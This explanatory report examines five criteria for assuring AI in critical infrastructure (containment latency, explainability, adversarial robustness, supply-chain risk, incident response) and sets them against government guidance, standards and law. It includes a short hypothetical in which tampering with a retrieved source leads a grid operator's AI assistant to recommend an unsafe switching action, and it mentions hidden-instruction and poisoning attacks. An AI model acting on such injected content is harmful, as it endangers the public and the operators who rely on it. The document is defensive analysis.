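# Five assurance criteria for AI in critical infrastructure: containment time, explainability, adversarial robustness, supply-chain risk and incident response

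## AI in critical infrastructure and the origin of the five criteria

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm the public, including energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Operators of these systems have used statistics and simple automation for decades. They are now adding machine learning, and increasingly the language models behind chatbots, for tasks such as spotting failing equipment and advising control-room staff. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare an AI failure at a bank, which might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off power and water. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in.

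Security researchers have developed many techniques for protecting AI systems, mostly in laboratories. It is much less clear which of them would still be useful in a power station. In August 2026, five researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed five criteria for judging this: detection-to-containment latency (roughly, how long it takes to bring unsafe AI behaviour under control), explainability, adversarial robustness, supply-chain risk mitigation and incident response. Their paper, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), is a "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that organises existing research and reports no new experiments.

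### Operational technology

Most of the conditions that make AI hard to use in infrastructure come from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The draft revision of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes industrial control systems, transport systems and building automation in OT. Office computing is called information technology (IT).

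The previous edition of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023, compares office IT with OT at length. In an office, the main concern is the confidentiality and integrity of data, and rebooting a machine to fix it is acceptable. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by the process, and a reboot may be unacceptable because the process runs continuously. Owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the user have to test a software update thoroughly before anyone installs it, and the system may then need to be revalidated. OT components often last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office components, so much of the equipment in service lacks encryption, error logging or even password protection, and has no spare computing power to add them. Some vendors withdraw support if the customer installs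 another company's security product without approval.

An AI safeguard may therefore be excellent and still be unsuitable for a treatment plant if it needs frequent retraining, a fast processor next to the equipment, or a weekly patch.

Many plants also have a separate layer of protection, the safety instrumented system. Its sensors, logic unit and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. The harm an AI error can do depends partly on whether this layer stays independent of the AI.

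Old and exposed equipment is a problem even before AI is added. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, October 2026) describes a white paper on the US government's operational technology (OT) that cited recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with non-operational equipment.

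### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other security agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

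- Level 0 holds the field devices: pressure sensors, flow meters, pumps, valves. Their readings are the raw material on which engineers train predictive models.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, small industrial computers that open a valve or start a pump according to programmed rules. Some newer ones also run a lightweight, pre-trained model that flags an abnormal reading on the spot.
- At level 2 are the supervisory systems and screens through which staff watch and steer one process. A model here can pick up early signs of a failing pump and alert the operator.
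- Level 3 covers the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past measurements. Predictive maintenance belongs here: a model estimates from months of data when a machine will need repair.
- Levels 4 and 5, which CISA treats together, are the business networks. A language model might help staff plan and document work, and other models might search OT and IT data together for signs of an intruder.

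The kinds of AI in this list differ in ways that matter for security. A predictive model takes measurements and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a bearing will fail. Its outputs fall within a fixed and usually small range, so engineers can test it against records of past events. A language model takes text and sometimes images and produces text. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. It can also state falsehoods fluently. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

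*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the current US government definition of agents as systems that receive information from an environment and autonomously execute actions in service of a goal. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier publications use "AI". An agent typically consists of a generative model and software that gives the model tools. Through these tools, a mistake in the model's text can change a setting or delete a file.

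The danger of a deployment depends on how much authority the operator gives the model, as well as on the type of model. An AI system can have one of three levels of authority: it may only advise, act after a person approves, or act alone within limits. The same leak-detection model could put a warning on a screen, propose closing a valve and wait for approval, or close the valve itself. CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes, from active ones, which influence control directly and where trouble can escalate before operators notice. A modest predictive model that controls a pump unsupervised can therefore deserve more scrutiny than a far more capable language model that drafts maintenance reports.

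Thapa and colleagues make limited authority the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. In their bounded deployment approach, an AI system has narrow permissions, reaches tools only through an intermediary that can block requests, and needs human approval at set points, and the operator can undo its actions. They also recommend granting authority in stages and separating advising from actuating.

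### How Thapa and colleagues derived the criteria

The five criteria come from the last step of a literature review. The CSIRO team searched academic databases, security and AI conferences, and government and company reports for work from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records and kept 226, excluding the rest for reasons such as having no connection to AI or to infrastructure.

They then coded these sources against fifty questions, ten for each of five aspects of risk: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system through data, models and suppliers, the spread of failures between systems, who actually has control when something goes wrong, and whether the organisation can respond. The questions include how far operators can correct or override an AI system during an incident, and how automation affects operators' skills. The team gave each aspect the same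 number of questions for balance, and later merged the fifty into 21 categories.

The literature covered the questions unevenly. The team assigned 157 sources to new capabilities, 40 to control, 35 to the capacity to respond and only 23 to the spread of failures (a source could count under several). They warn against reading these numbers, which measure how much people have published, as frequencies of incidents. The imbalance still matters for the criteria, because the team ties both latency and incident response to the spread of failures and the capacity to respond, two of the topics with the fewest sources.

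In a second pass they compared what researchers assume with what operators face. Researchers tend to assume experiments they can repeat offline, datasets they can inspect, a system with clear edges and an adversary with known limits. Against this the team set nine recurring constraints on operators:

1. continuous operation
2. limited testing windows
3. partial observability (staff see a model's outputs but not its reasoning)
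4. legacy equipment
5. a mixture of IT and OT data in incompatible formats
6. vendor opacity (the supplier will not, or contractually need not, reveal how a model works or where it came from)
7. safety-critical timing
8. low tolerance for false alarms
9. little time to intervene

The evidence for the nine constraints is uneven. The team illustrates each with one or two quotations, some from papers on rather different subjects. The quotation for limited testing windows concerns the danger of exposing AI agents to abnormal situations during training, which is a separate problem from a plant that can stop only twice a year. One of the quotations on vendor opacity comes from a paper on data poisoning in health-care AI. The coding exercise does not establish the constraints, though they are hardly in doubt, since NIST documents several of them in much more detail from the OT side.

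### The five criteria

The criteria restate the constraints as questions an operator can ask about a proposed safeguard. The constraints in the right-hand column come from Thapa and colleagues.

| Criterion | Definition | Motivating constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | The time from the onset of unsafe AI behaviour to confirmation that it is bounded | Safety-critical timing; little time to intervene |
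| Explainability | How far a person can learn why a system gave a particular output, in a form that supports the next decision | Partial observability; vendor opacity; low tolerance for false alarms |
| Adversarial robustness | How well a system keeps behaving acceptably when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs or surroundings | Attackers who adapt with the help of AI; manipulation upstream |
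| Supply-chain risk mitigation | How well an operator can verify the origin of models, data and services, control their updates and reverse them | Gaps in provenance; vendor opacity; dependencies shared between operators |
| Incident response | How well an organisation can contain, investigate and recover from an AI failure while the service keeps running | Continuous operation; limited testing windows; little time to recover |

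The name of the first criterion, "detection-to-containment", is misleading because the CSIRO team measures from the onset of the incident or unsafe behaviour, not from its detection. Detection is the first of several delays, followed by checking the alert, interpreting it, escalating, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. Detecting a problem within a second helps little if approval takes an hour. The end point is also a little loose, because the team accepts "authority handoff" as an alternative to containment, and handing a runaway process to a person does not by itself limit it.

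An invented case in the same paper illustrates the other criteria. The operator of an electricity transmission grid uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and support decisions. The assistant retrieves information from manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information.

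Explainability matters when the operator decides whether to accept the advice. Researchers often explain a model by showing which parts of the input most influenced its output. The operator here has more use for the advice's source and date, the system's uncertainty, any operating limit the action would violate, and the available fallback. Robustness concerns whether the tampering could work at all. Thapa and colleagues object to the usual test, which tries one kind of manipulation on one model, because a real attack may combine a poisoned document with stolen credentials and interference in the physical process. They want evidence of safety under such combinations. This standard is demanding because the number of combinations grows quickly.

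The tampered source is also a supply-chain failure. With good records, the grid operator could find out which document changed and who changed it, and restore the earlier version. The team adds that signatures and inventories establish only where a component came from and whether someone altered it, so a model with perfect records can still behave badly. Incident response covers what happens once someone suspects the assistant. Staff have to preserve its prompts, outputs and sources as evidence, withdraw its permissions, bring in the vendor, and keep electricity flowing in the meantime, possibly by running the grid manually.

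The five criteria follow less directly from the nine operator constraints than they appear to in the table. Adversarial robustness is based on threats, specifically adaptive attackers and upstream manipulation, and not on any of the constraints. The team does not cite two of the constraints, legacy equipment and mixed data formats, in its reasons for any criterion, although either can stop a safeguard from running at all. Another team could have derived four or seven criteria from the same constraints.

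### Limits and omissions

Thapa and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the coding as interpretive judgement and the corpus as extensive but incomplete, and acknowledge that questions fixed in advance may favour whatever fits the framework. They report no measure of how often independent coders agreed. They also state that the criteria "are not a complete compliance framework". The paper sets no thresholds for the criteria, such as a maximum containment time in seconds, a maximum success rate for attacks, or a minimum for a supplier's records. Operators have to derive these from the process at hand. Assessors can use the criteria to decide what to examine, but two competent assessors could still disagree about whether a given system passes.

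NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Of the five CSIRO criteria, explainability also appears in NIST's list, and adversarial robustness falls within "secure and resilient". NIST's framework treats supply-chain risk and incident response as tasks for an organisation rather than characteristics of a system. Containment time has no direct counterpart among the seven. The CSIRO list has nothing on fairness and no separate entry for privacy. NIST's characteristics are general enough to apply to AI used in hiring as well as in turbines. In April 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* announced work on a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure.

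The more serious omission is NIST's first characteristic, which the framework treats as the base for the others. None of the five criteria covers whether the AI system is right often enough when nobody is attacking it, because the review considered safety failures only where they touched on security concerns such as misuse, compromise or loss of control. An operator who used the five as a full checklist could approve a leak detector that is quick to contain, easy to explain, hard to attack and well documented but misses a third of all leaks.

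The criteria also omit model drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the training data, although Thapa and colleagues mention shifting conditions in their definition of operational trustworthiness. CISA lists drift and reliability as separate risks and notes that changes to a production process can degrade a model. Such changes are bound to happen in plants whose equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years.

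The third gap is that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. CISA lists this risk separately as well, while the CSIRO team covers it in one of the fifty questions and folds it into a category on workforce capability. Yet the team's incident-response criterion relies on manual fallback, which works only if staff can still run the plant by hand. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure is self-reported and does not isolate the effect of AI, so it cannot show that AI has eroded anyone's skills, but it does suggest that many organisations already have little capacity for manual operation.

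## What guidance, standards and law ask for

Public documents provide few of the thresholds that the CSIRO criteria leave open. Agencies and standards bodies have written a good deal about AI in infrastructure since 2025. Together, their documents touch on all five criteria, but they mostly don't set numbers. The existing numbers come largely from older rules on functional safety and grid security, which were written with conventional software in mind.

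The documents also differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice that an operator can ignore without penalty. Technical standards are voluntary too, until a law, a regulator or a contract makes one compulsory. Statutes are binding, but if a statute requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, somebody has to work out what that level is. Pendleton and colleagues write that few guardrails have emerged for the most acute risks of AI, and they want remedies now, while changing course is still practical.

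### The nine-agency guidance on AI in OT

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies gives the most specific advice. The agencies state that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law.

On containment, the agencies recommend that operators set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a chosen level of performance or safety. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation, and the plant's safety procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies suggest no values for the thresholds and no limit on how long the switch may take, but they warn that AI may miss the strict timing requirements of OT, which vary a lot between sectors.

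A threshold can't trigger until the measurement it depends on is available. If a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, the operator may have to wait 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right, so a threshold based on accuracy would trigger weeks late. The agencies' example of a monitored maintenance system applies statistical process control to the predictions themselves, with an algorithm that flags any predicted downtime far outside the usual range. This check doesn't require waiting for outcomes. It would catch a model that has started to produce odd values, but would miss one whose wrong predictions fall within the usual range.

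The agencies also rely heavily on human approval, advising operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Where an AI system updates control logic, they recommend building in points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible falsehoods. It is less clear whether this applies to models that only give advice, such as the CSIRO team's grid assistant, where the operator formally makes the decision. The agencies list false information given to decision makers as a cause of unsafe operating conditions, but they do not specify what advice is acceptable.

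On explainability, CISA and its partners recommend that operators request documentation of how an AI system reached its output and explore interpretable models where possible. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT, because those techniques are meant to help developers understand a model. Their more practical advice is to train staff to check AI outputs against something independent, such as a vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator who finds a pump cool and quiet has good reason to doubt an overheating alarm, whatever the model's reasoning was.

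For robustness, the agencies recommend regular attack exercises against the AI system, threat models that include manipulated inputs and data poisoning, and testing in stages. Tests should start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then to the live plant. The agencies set no pass mark for any stage.

They also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. A vendor can truthfully advertise a detector as 99% accurate even if most of its alarms are false. For example, suppose a detector checks a generator once a day, catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. If a fault is present on one day in 1,000, the detector will produce about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones in those 1,000 days, or roughly eleven false alarms for every true one.

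The advice on suppliers is the most concrete, and an operator could copy much of it into a contract. Vendors should disclose which AI features a product contains, provide a software bill of materials (a list of its software components) and state where they host the models. They should notify customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which goes further than the usual duty to disclose security flaws. The operator should control whether AI features are on and ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

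The agencies want existing incident response plans to include steps for when an AI system is attacked or fails. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell which actions were the AI's.

CISA and its partners illustrate the whole approach with a fictional organisation that is considering AI for the maintenance of an industrial generator. The system should detect potential failures 30 days in advance, and its data collection may use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness.

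Only one of these figures, the bandwidth limit, is listed as a safety and security requirement. The 30 days is a performance goal, and the other three are business targets. The example requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" without saying how rare, and it sets no minimum share of failures that the system must catch. The only risk it lists is that the organisation might replace equipment too early. The opposite error, in which the model declares a failing generator healthy, is surely worse, but an organisation that followed the example exactly would not record it.

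### NIST's unfinished work

NIST plans a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework, which would be closer to a specification. According to the April 2026 concept note, the profile is meant to address what NIST calls the sector's stringent requirements, including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and to emphasise adversarial robustness at every stage of a system's life. It is also meant to help operators give developers and suppliers requirements they can act on.

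NIST's note overlaps considerably with the CSIRO criteria. Fail-safe operation and graceful degradation relate to containment, although NIST mentions no times. NIST names explainability and adversarial robustness explicitly, and wants more visibility across the supply chain. The note is weakest on incident response. Its only example is an AI agent that responds to cybersecurity incidents by itself, and NIST does not explain how an operator should respond when that agent fails.

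Some of the other examples are optimistic. In one, a diagnostic assistant uses an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the models, data, software and services behind an AI system, to give traceable reasons for its recommendations. Such a list can show which model and data went into the assistant, but not why it recommended closing a particular valve. The requirement of deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, is also hard to meet with language models as developers usually configure them.

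The concept note has no thresholds or test methods, which is normal at this stage. NIST has invited operators and suppliers to join a community of interest and comment on drafts. Its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST appears not to have released a draft of the profile by early December.

Several related documents are also in draft. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which covers cybersecurity in organisations generally, and it received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). The draft revision of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* followed in September 2026, with comments open until 30 November. NIST's list of main changes includes new material on water systems, freight rail and other sectors, a reorganisation around its general Cybersecurity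 Framework, fuller advice on asset management and network monitoring, and an architecture that trusts no user or device by default, but it does not mention AI. NIST (2026) is also revising its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's incident-response guidelines as future work.

### Technical standards

CISA and its partners say that international standards for AI security were written mostly with office IT in mind. The agencies still point operators to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), including TS 104 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI.

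That specification, from 2025, is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Developers and operators have to keep track of their models and data, secure their supply chain, test systems before release, monitor them in use, and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI also asks developers to make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, such as by using explainable models. An auditor can check whether a company has an incident plan or ran a security test, but ETSI does not specify how many attacks a system must resist in the test or how soon the plan must contain a failure.

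Functional-safety engineering does set numerical limits. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, assigns each protective function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability that it will fail when needed must be below 1 in 10 at level 1, 1 in 100 at level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

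IEC 61508 also contains the closest thing to a test of containment time. It uses the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. For certain safety functions that must work continuously or often, the interval between automatic self-checks plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. Time is counted from the onset of the fault, because a fault that occurs just after one self-check may go unnoticed until the next. If a hazard develops within ten seconds and reaching a safe state takes four, the self-checks must run less than six seconds apart. The standard doesn't set these times, so engineers have to supply them for their own process.

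These limits are hard to apply to a learned model. Engineers normally justify a low failure probability with known hardware failure rates and strict methods for writing software, and neither works well for a neural network whose behaviour comes from training data. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 representative trials without a failure, or about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Even then, the result holds only if future inputs resemble the trials, and an attacker will look for inputs that do not. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 accordingly advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at levels 2 to 4.

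A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function. At one end, the AI is part of the function and can make its decisions, as when a model triggers an emergency shutdown. In other cases, the AI only diagnoses faults in a safety system or helps engineers develop one. AI that runs the ordinary process is further away, though it may cause the safety system to act more often. At the far end, separation and other controls keep the AI from affecting safety at all.

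The report combines this scale with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards suffice for the first class. They do not suffice for the second, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. No such methods are known for the third. A small, fixed model with few inputs might qualify for one of the first two classes, while a large language model inside a shutdown function would be very hard to place outside the third. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep the safety instrumented system separate from the AI system, because separation moves the AI system towards the harmless end of the scale without anyone having to understand the model.

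TR 5469 also discusses explainability and malicious inputs, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main binding law on the design of AI for infrastructure. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, AI can count as high-risk either because it is in a product that already needs a third-party safety assessment or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

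In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply these categories. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, sets out three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet to count as high-risk. It must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity" designated by a member state under a separate directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. A designated operator does not have to tell its AI supplier about the designation, but it can demand compliance in its procurement documents.

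The draft takes a narrow view of safety components. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Software that merely informs staff or makes operations cheaper does not count. McCann FitzGerald reports examples from both sides of the line:

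| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts network load |
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Water and gas | Serves as a pressure sensor in a water system | Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
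| Electricity | Detects anomalies in grid data to monitor load, stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand while separate systems handle safety |
| Electricity | Guards the physical perimeter | Monitors the grid's networks for cyberattacks |

The maintenance model in the pipeline example falls outside the high-risk duties because other safety systems still work if it fails, a separation that safety engineers also value. CISA's fictional generator project would probably fall outside them for the same reason, provided the generator has independent protection. The exclusion of cybersecurity tools is harder to defend on safety grounds. An AI system that isolates part of a network when it detects a possible intruder could interrupt a service by mistake, but under the draft such a tool is outside the infrastructure category if it is used only for cybersecurity.

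The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines "are not binding", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, adds that the draft came more than three months late and that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting it.

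For a high-risk system, Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties closest to the CSIRO criteria. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, the technical means it offers for explaining its output.
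- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to notice malfunctions, resist the temptation to trust the system too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must take appropriate measures against data poisoning, inputs crafted to cause errors and other attacks specific to AI.

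The Act's main containment measure is the stop procedure in Article 14, for which it sets no time limit. Stopping the system may also be the wrong goal. Halting an AI assistant is harmless if staff can carry on without it, but a model that balances a grid needs something to take over at once, so its "safe state" depends on equipment that the AI provider may never have seen. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but does not require any particular arrangement.

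Other articles deal with suppliers and incidents. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with its component suppliers that give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of many free and open-source components are exempt. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and serious incidents must be reported.

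Article 86 of the Act lets people demand an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but it expressly exempts the infrastructure category. The article gives no reason for the exemption. A plausible one is that the right suits decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, while a control system acts on a whole network. A household that loses power because an AI system shed load therefore cannot use Article 86 to find out why. Only the operator is entitled to information about the system, under Article 13. The CSIRO criterion is also about operators' needs.

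Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, moved the date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised, or harmonised, standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. Until those are published, each provider has to justify for itself what level of robustness is "appropriate".

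The effects of the sixteen-month postponement may last much longer than the delay itself. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act will not apply to infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because OT equipment stays in service for so long, a private operator that installs an AI controller in the autumn of 2027 could run it into the 2040s without meeting Articles 13 to 15. Frequent model updates might end the exemption earlier if regulators consider them a significant change.

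The amendment went further for machinery, taking it and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this in an opinion piece, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake. Similar equipment is used in ports, warehouses and power stations, where the infrastructure category would cover it only if it also met the three conditions in the draft guidelines.

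### Sector rules in North America

Binding cybersecurity rules have applied to electricity companies in the United States and much of Canada for well over a decade. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, which includes large power stations and high-voltage transmission but generally not local distribution. In the United States, federal regulators approve the standards, and companies that break them face fines.

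NERC wrote these rules for computer systems in general. They cover a device, including one that runs AI, if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A model that directly dispatches generators or opens circuit breakers would normally meet this test, but a maintenance model on the business network usually would not, even if its bad advice disabled a transformer a month later. The CSIRO team's assistant may or may not meet it, depending on how quickly a wrong switching action would do damage and whether the operator has time to question it.

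The 15 minutes decide only which devices the rules cover. A utility does not have to contain anything within that time.

For the more important systems in scope, a utility must control who has access, authorise and document changes, and plan for recovery. It must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and, within 35 days of each check, either install them or adopt a plan to reduce the risk another way. It must test its incident-response plan at least every 15 months. Its supply-chain plan must cover how vendors notify it of incidents and vulnerabilities, how it verifies that software is authentic and unaltered, and how it controls vendors' remote access.

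These duties suit an AI system as far as it behaves like other software. A utility can verify that a model file came unaltered from the vendor. But no vendor issues a patch that removes a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document. The duties do not suit drift either, because the model's accuracy falls while its file stays the same. The CIP standards also do not require a utility to explain an output or test a model against manipulated inputs, so it could satisfy every applicable rule and still know very little about how its AI would behave under attack.

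Banking supervisors have been more direct about AI. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. It covers human control, vendors, operational resilience, cybersecurity, testing and documentation, and includes illustrative risk tiers. Banks have a practical reason to take the framework seriously because examiners will use it.

### The documents compared

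In the table below, "recommendation" includes voluntary standards, and "general" marks a rule for all software, including AI. The AI Act requirements listed apply only to high-risk systems, starting in December 2027. The table omits NIST's draft OT guide because none of its announced changes concern AI.

| Document | Detection-to-containment latency | Explainability | Adversarial robustness | Supply-chain risk | Incident response |
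|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency OT guidance (CISA) | Recommendation: fallback thresholds, no values | Recommendation, with doubts about the tools | Recommendation: staged tests, no pass mark | Recommendation: detailed contract terms | Recommendation: add AI failures to plans |
| Concept note (NIST) | Planned topic: fail-safe operation | Planned topic | Planned topic | Planned topic | Silence on failures of the AI itself |
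| ETSI TS 104 223 | Silence on time limits | Recommendation | Recommendation: security tests, no pass mark | Recommendation | Recommendation: incident and recovery plans |
| IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Numeric test for some functions: safe state within the process safety time, from onset | Discussion only | Discussion only; numeric limits cover failures, not attacks | General recommendation | General recommendation |
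| EU AI Act | Binding duty: stop procedure, no time limit | Binding duty towards the operator; no right for the public | Binding duty: "appropriate" level, no number | Binding duty: written agreements with suppliers | Binding duty: suspend use, report serious incidents |
| NERC CIP | Silence on containment time; 15 minutes decides scope | Silence | Silence on attacks specific to AI | General binding duty | General binding duty, with a numeric test: exercise the plan every 15 months |

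## Mathematical models of the time from detection to containment

The numeric test of containment in IEC 61508 suits hardware faults that automatic equipment detects and handles. When an AI system misbehaves, the first sign may be a slight change in its outputs, and several people may have to agree on a response. Fairly simple mathematics can show whether that response fits within the time a plant allows, and which parts of it take longest.

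### The seven stages and the two clocks

Thapa and colleagues list seven stages between onset and containment. The latency *L* is their sum:

$$L = t_{detect} + t_{validate} + t_{interpret} + t_{escalate} + t_{approve} + t_{act} + t_{confirm}$$

The first term runs from the onset of the unsafe behaviour to the alarm. Staff then check whether the alarm is genuine, work out what it means, and pass it to someone with authority to act. That person approves a response, a person or machine carries it out, and a final check confirms that the unsafe condition is bounded. If stages overlap, as when an engineer phones the shift manager while still checking the alarm, the sum overstates *L*.

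Timing containment from detection leaves out the first term, the time from onset to detection, which can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose detector A raises the alarm 20 seconds after onset, when the signs are still faint, and staff need another 100 seconds to contain the problem. Detector B raises it after 200 seconds, when the fault is obvious, and staff contain it in another 30. B looks more than three times as fast when timed from detection, but containment takes 230 seconds from onset with B and 120 with A.

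Measuring from onset is hard because nobody sees the onset when it happens. Investigators have to reconstruct it from logs, and a model that drifts slowly may have no clear onset. In a test, the onset is easy to identify because the testers know when they introduced the fault.

### Process safety time

Containment is fast enough if the latency *L* is shorter than the plant's process safety time, the measure from IEC 61508, provided both are timed from the same moment. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short note from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the safety system should respond in time even under worst-case conditions.

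Engineers don't always measure the time available and the response time from the same moment. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on safety instrumented functions (SIFs), Dearden (2022) measures process safety time from the trip point, the preset reading at which the safety system acts, because it may be impossible to determine when the initiating event occurred. Suppose a hazard follows ten minutes after the initiating event and the reading crosses the trip point after four. Dearden's process safety time is then six minutes, so a response that takes eight minutes from the trip point would come two minutes too late, even though eight is less than ten.

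A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should respond within half the process safety time. The margin allows for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary because it doesn't account for how quickly equipment slows down or how long it stays in service. Over ten years, a 50% margin allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded. Dearden would rather estimate how slow the sensor, the logic unit and the valve or pump will each be at the end of their service period, and require the total to fit within the process safety time.

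The human stages of an AI response may also slow down as trained staff leave and the rest get less practice. Dearden's suggested growth rates cover only equipment and are partly guesses.

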